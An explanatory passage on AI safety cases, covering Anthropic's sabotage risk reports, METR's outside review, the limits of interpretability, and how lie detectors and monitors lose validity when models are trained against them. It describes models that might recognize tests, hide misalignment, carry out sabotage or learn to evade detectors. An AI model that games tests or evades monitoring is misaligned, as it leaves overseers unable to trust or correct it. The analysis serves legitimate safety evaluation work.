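A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main claim into narrower ones, so that a critic can point to the step that fails. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of possible arguments that a more dangerous future model wouldn't carry out sabotage. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on safeguards meant to work even if the model attempted sabotage, and the third on the incentives that training had given the model.

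In practice, interpretability has played a smaller part. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* calls this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. A February 2026 Anthropic report included exploratory interpretability work alongside tests of sabotage ability, checks on the model's written reasoning, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

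Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The one closest to a universal claim is that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

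Anthropic judges unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, so its overall conclusion is stronger than any one of them supports. As with the two checks, this is justified only if the four kinds of evidence wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that could recognize and pass every kind of test might undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

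For unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm is low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. This structure is sensible because it doesn't require proof that no such misalignment exists, but the conclusion then depends on how well the monitoring works.

### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

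They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) also used METR's own measurements of the model's abilities. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

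A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so it is attractive while interpretability is incomplete, but it weakens as models become more capable. Lindsey's finding that Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning suggests that this is already happening. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

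### How a partial catalogue can mislead

Barez and colleagues list false confidence as a risk of interpretability. A developer might hear that researchers have described 95% of a model's neurons and treat the model as 95% understood, even though the undescribed neurons and the interactions between neurons could matter most. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that tools for describing activations in words can report thoughts the model never had, and a fluent fabrication may be more convincing than a vague but accurate label.

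Weak evidence can increase risk if a developer relaxes other precautions because of it. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing lowered the probability of a hidden aim only from 10% to 8.2%. If the developer then cuts back on monitoring, and this doubles the chance that such an aim causes harm, the overall risk rises by more than 60%.

Automated audits could create this kind of false reassurance. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, audits before release caught models that were openly carrying out sabotage, but AI agents working alone missed subtler cases, which people had to find by reading the transcripts.

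A detector can also become misleading if developers train against it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 deceptive answers per million, and a detector flags 950 of them. If training removes exactly those 950, 50 remain and the detector flags none of them, so developers see the same result as if the model had become completely honest. The 95% detection rate measured before training no longer applies. If the remaining 50 answers earned high scores during training, the model may learn to give more like them.

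Training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest, rather than teach it to evade the detector, if the detector catches most lies, the model learns from prepared answers instead of its own attempts, and a penalty keeps it close to its original behavior. Developers can't confirm this with the same detector, so they need a separate one that has had no influence on training.

Keeping a detector out of training is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed models' written reasoning to the training signal. One error affected several models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided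 how much that mattered. A similar mistake could expose an activation monitor to training. Even without one, developers who keep retraining a model until it passes a detector are selecting for models that the detector misses.
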